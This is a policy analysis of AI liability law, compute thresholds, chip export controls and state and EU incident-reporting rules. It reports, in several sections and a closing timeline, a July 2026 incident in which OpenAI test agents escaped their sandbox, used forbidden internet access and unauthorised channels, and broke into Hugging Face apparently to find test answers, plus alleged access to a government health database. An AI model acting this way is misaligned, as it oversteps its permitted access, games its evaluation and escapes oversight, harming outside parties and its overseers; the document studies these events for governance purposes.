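The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, treats software, including AI systems, as a product. American courts are still arguing about whether software is one. EU member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and it covers products put on the market after that date. The 1985 directive still covers older products.

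A victim must prove a defect, the damage and the link between them, but doesn't have to prove carelessness. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence. They can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the victim shows that the claim is likely to be right. Damage includes medically recognised psychological harm, which matters for chatbot cases. If a product's defect and an outsider's act, such as an attack, together cause the harm, the company remains liable to the victim.

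The directive does not cover free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. It also provides no compensation for discrimination or for purely financial loss, such as a lost job.

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, to help people bring negligence claims over harms of that kind. Courts would, for example, have presumed in some cases that a company's fault had caused what the AI did. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025, saying it foresaw no agreement. Someone wrongly rejected by an AI hiring tool must therefore rely on national negligence law, discrimination law or data protection law, with the burdens of proof those laws set.

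### Attackers, escaped agents and harms without a culprit

In a misuse case, the company can argue that someone else chose to do the harm. A suit by Vandana Joshi, a widow, over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University (FSU) tests that defense. She alleges that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan and that OpenAI should have built it to withdraw from such conversations and alert a human. Rinkerman explains that she also relies on OpenAI's power to suspend the gunman's account. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, OpenAI replies that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn that could have prevented the shooting.

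Under the Florida precedents that Conway applied in Garcia's case, a company owes a duty of care when it creates a foreseeable risk that it can control. OpenAI can read conversations and close accounts, but a developer that publishes a model's weights can do neither once someone has downloaded them. If courts tie the duty to continuing control, developers could face less liability for publishing weights, even though that form of release is the hardest to undo, unless courts treat publication itself as careless.

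Loss of control creates a different obstacle, because the victims and the public may not learn what happened. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) alleges that hundreds of AI agents escaped a protected environment at OpenAI in July 2026 and hacked an outside platform, and that OpenAI noticed only days later. The fund and three other advocacy groups are also suing Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX. They describe other incidents, including unauthorised access to an Australian government health database. No court has tested these allegations.

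A company of OpenAI's size could easily pay damages for a break-in of this kind. But the victims' losses may be too small to justify a lawsuit, and what they know about the incident comes largely from the developers. Bernard and Hendrix note that the eight states cite OpenAI's admissions about the July incident, and Iowa has added a separate claim over how the company tests autonomous agents. The advocacy groups want an injunction, a court order governing how the companies behave from now on. That would work more like regulation than damages, with a judge deciding which precautions are necessary.

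No one can sue a company just for rushing a product to market, but plaintiffs do cite haste as evidence of carelessness. Florida alleges that OpenAI put speed to market ahead of safety, and a jury that believed this would be more likely to find negligence. An injured person would still have to show that the missing safety work would have prevented the injury. Higher damages may also change the pace of competition between companies, which is a separate effect from making any one company more careful.

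Liability can do almost nothing to prevent diffuse social harm, because the conduct behind it is lawful and American negligence law rarely compensates purely financial losses. Florida has come closest to suing over harm to society at large, by claiming that ChatGPT is a public nuisance because it encourages addiction and cognitive decline, among other things. Rinkerman asks how a court would remove such a nuisance.

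### When the harm exceeds what the company can pay

Economists call a company judgment-proof if it cannot pay for the full harm it might cause, which gives it less reason to take care. For example, a hypothetical developer is about to train a model that has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The expected loss to society is the harm multiplied by its probability, or $1 billion. Courts could recover at most $20 billion from the developer, so under strict liability it expects to pay a thousandth of that, or $20 million.

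A precaution that costs $100 million would halve the chance of disaster. On average, it would save society $500 million but the developer only $10 million, so a developer that cares only about money would not take it. A negligence rule gives the developer slightly more incentive, because a developer that takes reasonable care owes nothing. The precaution would then save the developer its full expected liability of $20 million, which is still far less than the precaution costs.

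The largest developers are now worth much more than $20 billion. Florida's complaint, which Rinkerman summarises, put OpenAI's valuation at about $850 billion. The next table repeats the strict liability calculation for different limits on what the owners could lose.

| Most the owners can lose | Expected cost to them without the precaution | What the $100 million precaution saves them | Do they take it? |
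|---|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | $20 million | $10 million | No |
| $200 billion | $200 million | $100 million | They break even |
| $850 billion | $850 million | $425 million | Yes |
| $1 trillion | $1 billion | $500 million | Yes |

The large change from the first row to the third weakens the claim that liability cannot influence the leading companies at all. However, a valuation reflects what investors expect a company to earn, and those expectations might collapse on the day of a disaster, leaving victims with little to collect. The owners would still lose their shares, so the threat of liability could make them careful even if the victims went mostly unpaid.

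The result also depends on the chance of losing in court. If a court would hold the company liable only one time in five, because the cause is hard to prove, the $425 million saving falls to $85 million and the precaution again costs the company more than it saves. A larger disaster can also leave the company with too little incentive. If the potential harm is $10 trillion, a $1 billion precaution that halves the risk saves society $5 billion, but the company worth $850 billion still saves only $425 million. The first row still describes many smaller developers, including some that could publish a dangerous model's weights.

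### Making developers bear the rest

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, proposes collecting part of the missing payment before any disaster. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he argues for punitive damages, which are payments beyond compensation, when an AI system causes a modest harm in a way that could easily have been a catastrophe. In the invented case, the possible harm exceeds the developer's $20 billion by $980 billion, so the developer can ignore an expected loss of $980 million. If the same flaw also has a 1-in-10 chance of causing a near miss, a court could make the developer face that whole $980 million by charging $9.8 billion for the near miss. The precaution would then be worth taking if it also halved the chance of a near miss.

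If the chance of a near miss is only 1 in 100, the award would have to be $98 billion, which the developer can't pay either. The scheme therefore works only for dangers that give frequent warnings, and a model that behaved well until it could do enormous damage would give none. The award is also hard to reconcile with American constitutional law. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be valid. If the near miss did $10 million of damage, an award of $9.8 billion would be 980 times the compensation. Courts also usually reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, a requirement Weil wants to drop. A jury would have to estimate the probability of something that never happened. Developers would also have a new reason to conceal near misses.

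Nuclear power offers another model. Since 1957 the Price-Anderson Act has required American reactor operators to carry financial cover in exchange for a limit on their liability. Insurers now provide $500 million per site. If an accident caused more damage than that, all the operators would contribute to a shared pool, which brings the total to roughly $16 billion. The operator's cover also pays for claims against suppliers, so victims don't have to work out which firm was at fault.

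In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), Cristian Trout proposes a similar system for AI. Frontier developers would bear strict, exclusive and capped liability for the most serious incidents, and the law would require them to insure against it. Victims would know whom to sue, and companies could plan for a known maximum. However, the cap would again weaken the developer's incentive to take care. With a cap of $16 billion, the invented developer would expect to pay even less than it does with $20 billion at stake. Nuclear operators have other reasons to take care, including a federal regulator that licenses and inspects them. Exclusive liability would also release a wealthy supplier in a position like Google's in Garcia's case.

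Compulsory insurance can reduce risk as well as guarantee payment. An insurer that expects to pay claims may inspect the developer, demand precautions and charge safer companies less. If it can't tell a safe developer from a dangerous one, it charges both the same and the incentive disappears. Insurers set prices from past losses, but they have no record of AI catastrophes to use. Even with accurate prices, no private insurer could cover a $1 trillion loss, which is 2,000 times the $500 million available for a reactor site.

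Trout therefore proposes, in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024), that the government act as insurer of last resort. It would cover losses too large for anyone else and charge each developer a fee based on its risk. The hypothetical developer would pay $980 million for the uninsurable part. Halving the risk would cut the fee by $490 million, so the $100 million precaution would pay for itself before any disaster and without a lawsuit.

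The fee's effect then depends on how officials estimate the risk. If they put the chance at 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 1,000, the precaution cuts the fee by only $49 million and the developer skips it. Trout would survey experts, including the developers, using a scoring method that rewards honest answers. But the experts whom Saeri and colleagues surveyed put the chance of catastrophe many times higher than forecasters in tournaments had, partly because the two groups defined catastrophe differently. An error of that size could make the fee too small to influence developers or large enough to ruin them. Setting it too low would also encourage risk-taking at taxpayers' expense.

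### The case that liability chills useful products

Companies pay for the harm their products do but collect only part of the benefit. If a chatbot talks one user out of self-harm but fails another, the company may be sued over the failure and earn nothing extra for the success. The cheapest way to avoid lawsuits may be to end every conversation about distress, including those that would have helped. The same reasoning applies to medical questions from people who cannot afford a doctor.

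In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, the law professor Goldman warned that plaintiffs' lawyers could use these suits to "overrun and extinguish the AI industry". He also thought early wins might be giving plaintiffs false hope. The first warning looks exaggerated so far, since OpenAI has kept growing while the suits multiply. Smaller companies have less money for lawyers and may give up sooner.

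Evidence from other industries suggests that the effect of liability depends on its amount. Viscusi and Moore, in *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (1993), found that American manufacturers facing low to moderate liability costs did more product research, which is consistent with the threat of lawsuits pushing them towards safer designs. At very high costs, the effect reversed. Galasso and Luo examined such a case in *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (2022). In the early 1990s, lawsuits over failed jaw implants frightened the companies that supplied the plastics, and innovation in medical implants fell sharply.

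The plastics suppliers earned little from implants compared with what a lawsuit could cost them, so they had good reason to stop selling to implant makers. A cloud provider that earns little from a small chatbot company might make the same choice if courts treat it as the maker of a component. The ruling that let Garcia pursue Google gives victims a defendant who can pay, but it also gives suppliers a reason to avoid startups, including careful ones. A negligence rule weakens that reason, because a supplier that has taken reasonable care owes nothing. But this works only if suppliers can tell beforehand what a court will regard as reasonable, and no American court has yet decided that for chatbots.

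## Testing what controls on computing power can prevent

Controls on compute can limit what a developer is able to train, because training a frontier model requires thousands of advanced chips. Liability, by contrast, gives a developer reasons to be careful but leaves it free to train any model it can afford.

### Why governments can control chips

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives four reasons why chips are easier to control than the other ingredients of a model. Large training projects can be detected because they fill data centres and use a lot of electricity. Sellers can withhold chips from a buyer. Officials can count chips and measure their speed. Very few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of the world's most advanced AI chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces, and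 Nvidia designs most of the AI chips in data centres.

Software is much harder to control because people can copy it. Barnett (2026) estimates in *The Closing Window* that the weights of the top open-weight models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive.

The number of chips needed for training is far harder to hide. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, calculate that one Nvidia A100, an older AI chip, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at full speed. Training a model that takes 10^25 operations (a 1 followed by 25 zeros) would therefore occupy 5,000 of these chips for almost eleven weeks, and one that takes 10^26 would occupy 50,000 for as long. Real projects need more chips because they rarely run at full speed.

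Sastry and colleagues describe three uses for controls on computing power. Governments can see who is training what, for example by making cloud companies report their largest customers. They can influence who gets chips by subsidising some buyers and refusing others. They can enforce rules about training, perhaps with chips that will not work together in large numbers until several parties approve. In 2024, some of these ideas were already being tried, while others still needed basic research.

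### Thresholds as a filter

Lawmakers use training compute mainly to decide which models deserve attention. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) note in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* that California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act sets its threshold at 10^26. Using outside estimates, they place the models of France's Mistral and Canada's Cohere below California's threshold.

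Crossing a computing-power threshold triggers duties such as testing and reporting, but it doesn't change the model. Any benefit comes from what the testing and reporting reveal and how people respond. These duties don't apply to a dangerous model trained with too little computing power to cross the threshold.

Heim and Koessler accept this limit and argue that training compute is still the best first filter. Models trained with more compute tend to be more capable, and more capable models can do more damage if they fail or someone misuses them. A developer can estimate the amount of compute before training starts, when there is no model to test, and the cloud company renting out the chips can check it. The filter also spares small developers, who can't afford that much compute. A company that uses less compute to stay under the threshold will usually end up with a weaker model. They would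 then have regulators choose safety measures based on tests of what each model can do.

Hooker (2024) makes the fullest case against thresholds in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, calling them "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Small models often outperform much larger ones. Aya 23 8B, for instance, easily outperformed BLOOM 176B despite having 4.5 percent as many parameters. Better data and training methods can replace compute, and researchers have a poor record of predicting which abilities will appear at which scale. Hooker also found no published justification for choosing 10^25 or 10^26 operations over any other number, and warned that vague rules for counting operations would leave loopholes.

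Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. The number of parameters is an unreliable measure of training compute, because a developer can train a small model for longer on more data. Hooker's complaint that no model in use had reached 10^26 is also out of date, since the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that the largest training runs have now likely passed it.

But a newer case supports her main point. OpenAI's GPT-5 used less training compute than its predecessor GPT-4.5 because OpenAI focused on further training a smaller model, according to a summary in *AI software progress*, a collection from the research group Epoch AI. But GPT-5 was much more capable. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined 38 tests into a single scale, on which GPT-5 scored 2.65 and GPT-4.5 scored 2.09. The leading models were gaining about 0.55 a year, so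 the difference amounts to about a year's progress. A regulator who used training compute to rank the two models by capability would have wrongly placed GPT-4.5 higher.

The case is also evidence against Heim and Koessler's recommendation to count only the compute used in the main training run. They recommend this because later training usually adds about 1 percent to the total and repeated recounting is impractical. But they acknowledge that later improvements can improve a model as much as multiplying its training compute by 5 to 20 would. The EU's rules suggest counting compute from both the main run and later training.

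Neither method counts the compute used to run a model. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) points out that a user can make a model below the threshold perform like one above it by letting it work on a problem for longer. This has limits, and a model at the level of GPT-4, released in 2023, might be unable to make good use of 100,000 times its usual running compute.

Hooker suggests replacing the fixed threshold with one that moves each year to select a set percentage of new models, and combining compute with other measures in a risk index. A percentage would keep the workload steady, but regulators would examine the same share of models whether all of them were harmless or all were dangerous. Heim and Koessler reply that better measures, such as tests of ability, come too late to serve as a first filter. They also think Hooker understates how far existing laws use compute only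 to select models. The dispute therefore depends largely on what regulators do after selecting a model. A crude filter can be useful if they test the models it selects, but Hooker's objections are serious if they treat every model below the threshold as safe.

### How quickly a threshold goes out of date

Better methods and data reduce the compute needed to reach a given ability. If the requirement fell threefold each year, a model that needs 10^26 operations today would need about 3.3 × 10^25 next year and 1.1 × 10^25 the year after. After about 2.1 years, a developer could match it with less than 10^25 operations and stay below even the EU's threshold.

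The rate is probably faster. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from February 2026, gives a best guess of about tenfold a year, counting all stages of training, with an 80 percent chance that the figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. The *International AI Safety Report* gives a lower range of twofold to sixfold, from a 2024 study. At the high end, *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* bases its estimate on which models matched an existing ability with the least compute, averaging the trends with weights the author chose by judgement.

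| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Where the rate comes from | Time for 10^26 to become 10^25 |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | Low end of Epoch AI's range | 3.3 years |
| 3-fold | The example above | 2.1 years |
| 6-fold | High end of the *International AI Safety Report*'s range | 1.3 years |
| 10-fold | Epoch AI's best guess | 1 year |
| 50-fold | High end of Epoch AI's range | 7 months |

Nobody has measured the rate well, because companies often keep their training compute secret and the tests researchers use to compare models become too easy within a few years. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli 2026) found that published estimates still differed by a factor of ten in October 2026. A legislature that sets a compute threshold today can't know whether the threshold will need revising in several months or several years.

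Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 13-fold a year. Putting 13 into the threshold calculation would be a mistake, even though it is close to Epoch AI's best guess, because it measures the fall in the price of running a model, not in the compute needed to train one. Running a model gets cheaper when chips improve or sellers cut their margins, but neither reduces the number of operations in training. A developer may even spend more on training to get a small model that is cheap to run. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that prices fell five- to tenfold a year and attributed about a threefold annual fall to more efficient algorithms.

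Lawmakers who want to update a threshold must also choose whether to raise or lower it. The training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). At that rate, California would have to raise its threshold from 10^26 to 2.5 × 10^27 operations within two years to keep covering only the largest models. It would instead have to lower the threshold to 10^24 over the same period to keep covering every model with the abilities that take 10^26 operations to train today, if the compute needed for those abilities falls tenfold a year. 5,000 A100s running at full speed could perform 10^24 operations in about a week, so the lower threshold would cover many more developers.

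If a compute threshold stays fixed, regulators miss newer models that match older models' abilities with less compute, while the number of models above the threshold keeps growing. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecast that 165 models would exceed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, and that 81 would exceed 10^26.

### Export controls and the remote-access rule

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but Chinese companies could still rent these chips in other countries. A developer in Beijing could send its data to a data centre in Malaysia, train a model there and download the weights without importing any chips.

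A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 targets this arrangement. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide, explains that exporters now need a licence for advanced chips going into data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent company, in China, Macau or other places under a US arms embargo. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where officials fear buyers will pass them on. Qualifying American-owned buyers in those five countries are exempt, subject to reporting.

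This changes decisions for chip exporters and data-centre operators. Operators must now find out who ultimately owns a customer, which is difficult if the customer hides its ownership through a chain of companies. The effect will also depend largely on how much computing power officials treat as significant.

The rule is meant to stop companies from using foreign data centres to get around existing controls, according to the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026). This stated purpose does not concern how carefully developers test their models. BIS justifies the rule on grounds of national security and says that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never before seen a BIS rule that BIS did not write.

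### Whether the controls hold China back

The rule is too new to have measurable results, so the most direct evidence of its likely effect is a prediction by an affected company. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (*The Business Times*, 2026) cites unnamed sources who said that the Chinese developer Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all overseas access. That would be a large effect, but a company in Moonshot's position may have reasons to overstate the damage to officials or understate it to investors.

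Despite the controls, the best open-weight models are Chinese, and they trail the best American models by some months. Sebastian Raschka reported in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, led the open-weight models on one index in early December. Epoch AI notes that another Chinese developer, DeepSeek, seemed to catch up with OpenAI's o1 within months with less training compute.

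The size of the gap does not show how much of it the controls caused, because Chinese developers might have trailed or drawn level without them. Efficiency gains give a rough estimate of the delay to expect. If a Chinese developer has a tenth of its rival's compute but equally good methods, it can reach a given ability once the compute needed falls tenfold. That would take one year at Epoch AI's best guess and 2.1 years at the threefold annual rate. On this reasoning, chip controls delay Chinese models but do not prevent them, and faster efficiency gains shorten the delay.

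The wait may be longer if better methods mainly help developers with the most chips. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that much of the measured gain in efficiency came from scaling up compute. According to Epoch AI's account of the paper's experiments, an older design needed 6.3 times as much compute as a modern one at 10^15 operations, and 26 times as much at 3 × 10^16. A developer without many chips would then miss part of the gain. However, the experiments stopped at 10^18 operations, about a hundred-millionth of what a frontier model uses.

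### Smuggling and distillation

A company that cannot buy or rent chips legally may smuggle them. Barnett notes that smuggled chips leave few of the sales and financial records that officials would use to find them. Smuggling is a smaller problem for controls meant to keep a country's developers ahead than for controls meant to keep a particular dangerous ability out of everyone's hands. Five thousand smuggled A100s would hardly help a Chinese developer overtake a rival whose data centre holds the equivalent of more than a million newer chips, but they could train a model at the EU's threshold in about three months.

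In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model many questions and trains its own model to give similar answers. It can do this through an ordinary customer account, without owning the chips that trained the stronger model. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, an early language model that kept 97 percent of the ability of the model it was distilled from, for about 3 percent of the training compute. If the same ratio held today, a developer could use 3 × 10^24 operations to distil a model that took 10^26 to train, which is below both the Californian and the European thresholds. DistilBERT was tiny by current standards, so the ratio for a frontier model may be quite different.

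*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) treats distillation as a general weakness of compute rules. It adds that fine-tuning, or training an existing model a little further, typically takes less than 1 percent of the original compute. Chip controls have little effect on either practice. The developer of the stronger model is better placed to act. It can watch for customers who collect answers in bulk or refuse them service, though it may struggle to tell them from ordinary heavy users. A developer that distils also needs someone else to have trained the stronger model first, so distillation is better suited to catching up than to taking the lead.

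### Enforcing a limit on training

A government could go further and forbid training above a certain size. Barnett describes how an international ban might work. States would move all large groups of AI chips into monitored data centres, track every new chip from the factory, and let rivals verify that nobody was training above the limit. They would also restrict research into more efficient training, because better methods would otherwise let developers train dangerous models below the limit. Barnett expects that a ban without some restriction on research would hold back AI progress for only a few months.

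Such a ban has to take effect before the dangerous model exists. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few. Once the weights exist, other states have no reliable way to verify that the developer has deleted every copy. To enforce the ban at that point, inspectors would have to find and monitor very small groups of chips, including some in military sites that states may refuse to open.

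A developer might also evade the ban by spreading one training run across many sites, each below the size that inspectors monitor. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored sites or looking for unusual data traffic between them, but admits that a skilled adversary might hide the traffic. Claims about the effects of such an agreement rest on argument because none is in force.

### The five test risks

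| Test risk | Seeing who trains what | Deciding who gets chips | Enforcing a limit on training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm to a chatbot user | Very little effect | Very little effect | Very little effect, since ordinary products can use smaller models |
| Misuse by an attacker | Early notice of a powerful model, if someone then tests it | Can delay a hostile state that wants to train its own | Can prevent a dangerous model, but only before training |
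| Loss of control inside a developer | Notice before any public release | Export controls leave American developers free to buy chips | Can stop a training run, but not the internal use of an existing model |
| Racing | Can help rivals check an agreement | Disputed | Can bind competitors together, if their governments agree |
| Diffuse social harm | Very little effect | Can spread or concentrate access to AI | Might slow new systems, but existing ones stay in use |

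Compute controls do least to protect chatbot users from injury. The decisions that affect their safety, such as whether to check ages or reward long conversations, don't require extra chips. A companion app can also run on a small model or one trained years ago. A large model behind the app may exceed a compute threshold, but California's frontier law focuses on catastrophic risks.

Controls on computing power work best against misuse when the attacker would have to train a model, because an attacker who can download open weights needs only enough chips to run them. Sastry and colleagues also warn that small specialised models can have dangerous abilities. An attacker could train one with far less computing power than a threshold designed for general-purpose models.

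Knowing who is training which models could be more useful for preventing loss of control, because large training runs are visible months before any public release. Officials could then ask what safeguards the developer has. But they can't tell from the number of chips what permissions an AI agent has or whether anyone reads its logs. The agents that allegedly escaped in July 2026 belonged to OpenAI, an American company, so stricter limits on Chinese companies would not have affected them.

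Training thresholds also don't count the compute a developer uses to run AI agents that do its research. Tadepalli modelled this with a fixed number of chips and human researchers, and progress accelerated without outside help in 49 percent of the simulations. If that happened, AI could advance faster even in a country that had stopped all growth in its chip supply, and any threshold would go out of date sooner. However, the model leaves out shortages of compute for training and experiments, which could slow the process, and its results depend heavily on the same uncertain rate of efficiency progress.

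An employer who replaces staff with AI usually rents an existing model, so a limit on new training runs comes too late to affect that decision. The distribution of chips has more influence on who owns the most capable systems than on whether employers use them to replace staff. Public subsidies can help universities and smaller firms build their own systems, but Sastry and colleagues warn that control over compute can also concentrate power in a few governments or companies.

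### Whether export controls ease racing

One argument for export controls is that they ease racing by reducing the fear of falling behind. Barnett observes that a state risks losing ground to rivals if it slows its own AI development. If China is a year behind instead of three months, an American government has more time to demand safety tests without giving up the lead. Controls may also teach officials to track chips, a skill they would need to verify a later agreement with China.

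The opposing view is that the controls convince China it is in a race and give it stronger reasons to compete. Sastry and colleagues warn that restrictions encourage evasion and decoupling, in which a country builds its own supply chain. Building one could take many years because ASML's machines are so hard to reproduce. If China succeeded, the United States would lose much of its power to withhold chips, and a later agreement would be harder for both countries to verify. A government that expected tighter limits might also stockpile chips in secret.

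Both arguments depend on how the leader uses its lead. Slowing a rival does not make an American developer careful, and BIS announced the remote-access rule without mentioning any requirement that American companies use the extra time for safety work. Many of those companies' closest competitors are also American. In late 2025, Ho and colleagues found that the ten most capable models were within about 0.2 points of each other on their scale, or roughly four months of progress, with OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI all in the group. An executive at one of these companies who worries about the other two has the same reason to shorten testing no matter how many chips China can buy.

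## Testing what disclosure and incident reporting can prevent

Officials who count chips can tell that a company is training a large model, but not how the company tests it or what goes wrong during the tests. Disclosure rules require the company to report this information. These rules don't restrict the model, so they reduce a risk only if someone reads the disclosure and changes a decision because of it. A regulator might open an investigation, a hospital might buy from another supplier, a court might treat a broken promise as evidence of carelessness, or a journalist might embarrass the company into fixing the problem.

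Incident reporting can prevent harm only if someone in the company notices the problem, the company reports it, a reader understands the report, and that reader is able and willing to act. If each of these four steps succeeds 80 percent of the time, independently of the others, all four succeed about 41 percent of the time.

### What three American states require

Most duties in California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) fall on large frontier developers, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). These are companies that had revenue above $500 million in the previous year and have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations.

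A large developer must publish a safety framework explaining how it tests for catastrophic risks, decides whether to release a model and protects unreleased weights. When it releases a model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and say how far outsiders took part. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule of its choice, it must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using a model internally, before or without public release. It must also report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Smaller frontier developers must report incidents too, but the act's fines apply only to large developers.

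New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act has the same core as California's rules, and the Carnegie Endowment (2026) noted that New York had chosen to match those rules instead of adding a different set. In practice the act covers a handful of companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, according to Bloomberg Government's *New York's RAISE Act Is the Blueprint for AI Regulation to Come*.

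Illinois went further in July 2026 with its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, or SB 315. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first state law to require developers to hire an independent auditor every year. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* explains that auditors must know frontier-model safety and have no financial conflicts, and that developers must publish a redacted version of each audit. But the developer chooses the auditor. In the environmental trials that Guha and colleagues cite, auditors were less truthful when the firm they inspected was paying them.

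| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act, for the most capable models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 January 2026 | January 2027 | 1 January 2027, but frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |
| Time to report an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes | No, but the EU's AI Office can evaluate a model itself |
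| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives the dates for Illinois, and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* gives the state's fines. Its 72-hour deadline comes from the Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*. *Most States Are Regulating AI Despite President Trump's Opposition to State-Level Laws* gives the starting date for New York.

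### Whether a published promise binds anyone

SB 53 requires a large developer to describe its plans in a framework and follow it. The state's attorney general can seek a fine if the developer fails to do so or makes a materially misleading statement about its compliance.

But the act sets no minimum standard for what a company promises in its framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) points out that a company could admit to doing "essentially nothing" about these risks and still comply. A company could also drop a promise by publishing a new version of its framework. SB 53 requires the company to justify a material change within 30 days, but nobody has to accept the justification.

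A law that fines a company for breaking its promises gives it some reason to promise less. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* cites a finding by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or abandoned promises to pause development near certain danger levels. Competition could explain these changes as easily as the law could.

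Supporters see the lack of fixed standards as a strength. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), which compares the three state laws, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* praises SB 53 for leaving companies room to experiment. This is a good argument against writing one safety test into a statute, but a weaker one against Illinois-style audits, because an auditor can check whether a company did what it promised without deciding what it should promise.

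The fines may also be too small to make a company report something embarrassing. Suppose a report would cost a company $20 million in lost sales, and the state would find out about half of all concealed incidents. With a $1 million fine, concealment would cost $500,000 on average, so a company that feared only the fine would conceal the incident. If the company had $20 billion in revenue, the largest European fine would be $600 million, and concealment with the same chance of detection would cost up to $300 million on average.

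### Europe's duties for general-purpose models

A company that offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU usually has to keep technical documentation, give information about the model to businesses that build on it, and publish a summary of the training data. If the model poses systemic risk, the company must also assess and reduce that risk and report serious incidents to the AI Office.

A serious incident is one that leads, directly or indirectly, to a death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. This definition is much broader than California's, but it still depends on harm. A voluntary code of practice adds that companies should report serious cybersecurity breaches involving their models within five days.

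Companies and lawyers disagree about how far the duty to report incidents extends. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a library of shared software. OpenAI also has not said whether it told the AI Office about the June breach of an Australian government health portal. The institute suggests that uncertainty about the duty's scope may be part of the reason.

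The AI Office has more power than California's emergency office to act on a report. It can demand documents, test the model and, if necessary, order the company to restrict or withdraw it. SB 53 lets the Californian office review reports and pass them on, but gives it no power to stop a model.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, with some of the usual safeguards switched off. AI agents running on those models left the test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were apparently looking for the answers to the test, and nobody had told them to do this. About 700 agents joined the attack, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Hugging Face reported in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that the intruders had reached a limited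 set of internal datasets and several credentials, and that it had found no tampering with the public models it hosts.

Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent communicating through an unauthorised channel and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident after agents cause an outage, but the leaders handling it do not grasp the wider problem |
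| 10 to 12 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the break-in without knowing whose agents were responsible |
| 19 July | A security alert prompts OpenAI to investigate |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the break-in |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces its role |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes a technical report, and the research groups METR and Redwood Research publish their own |

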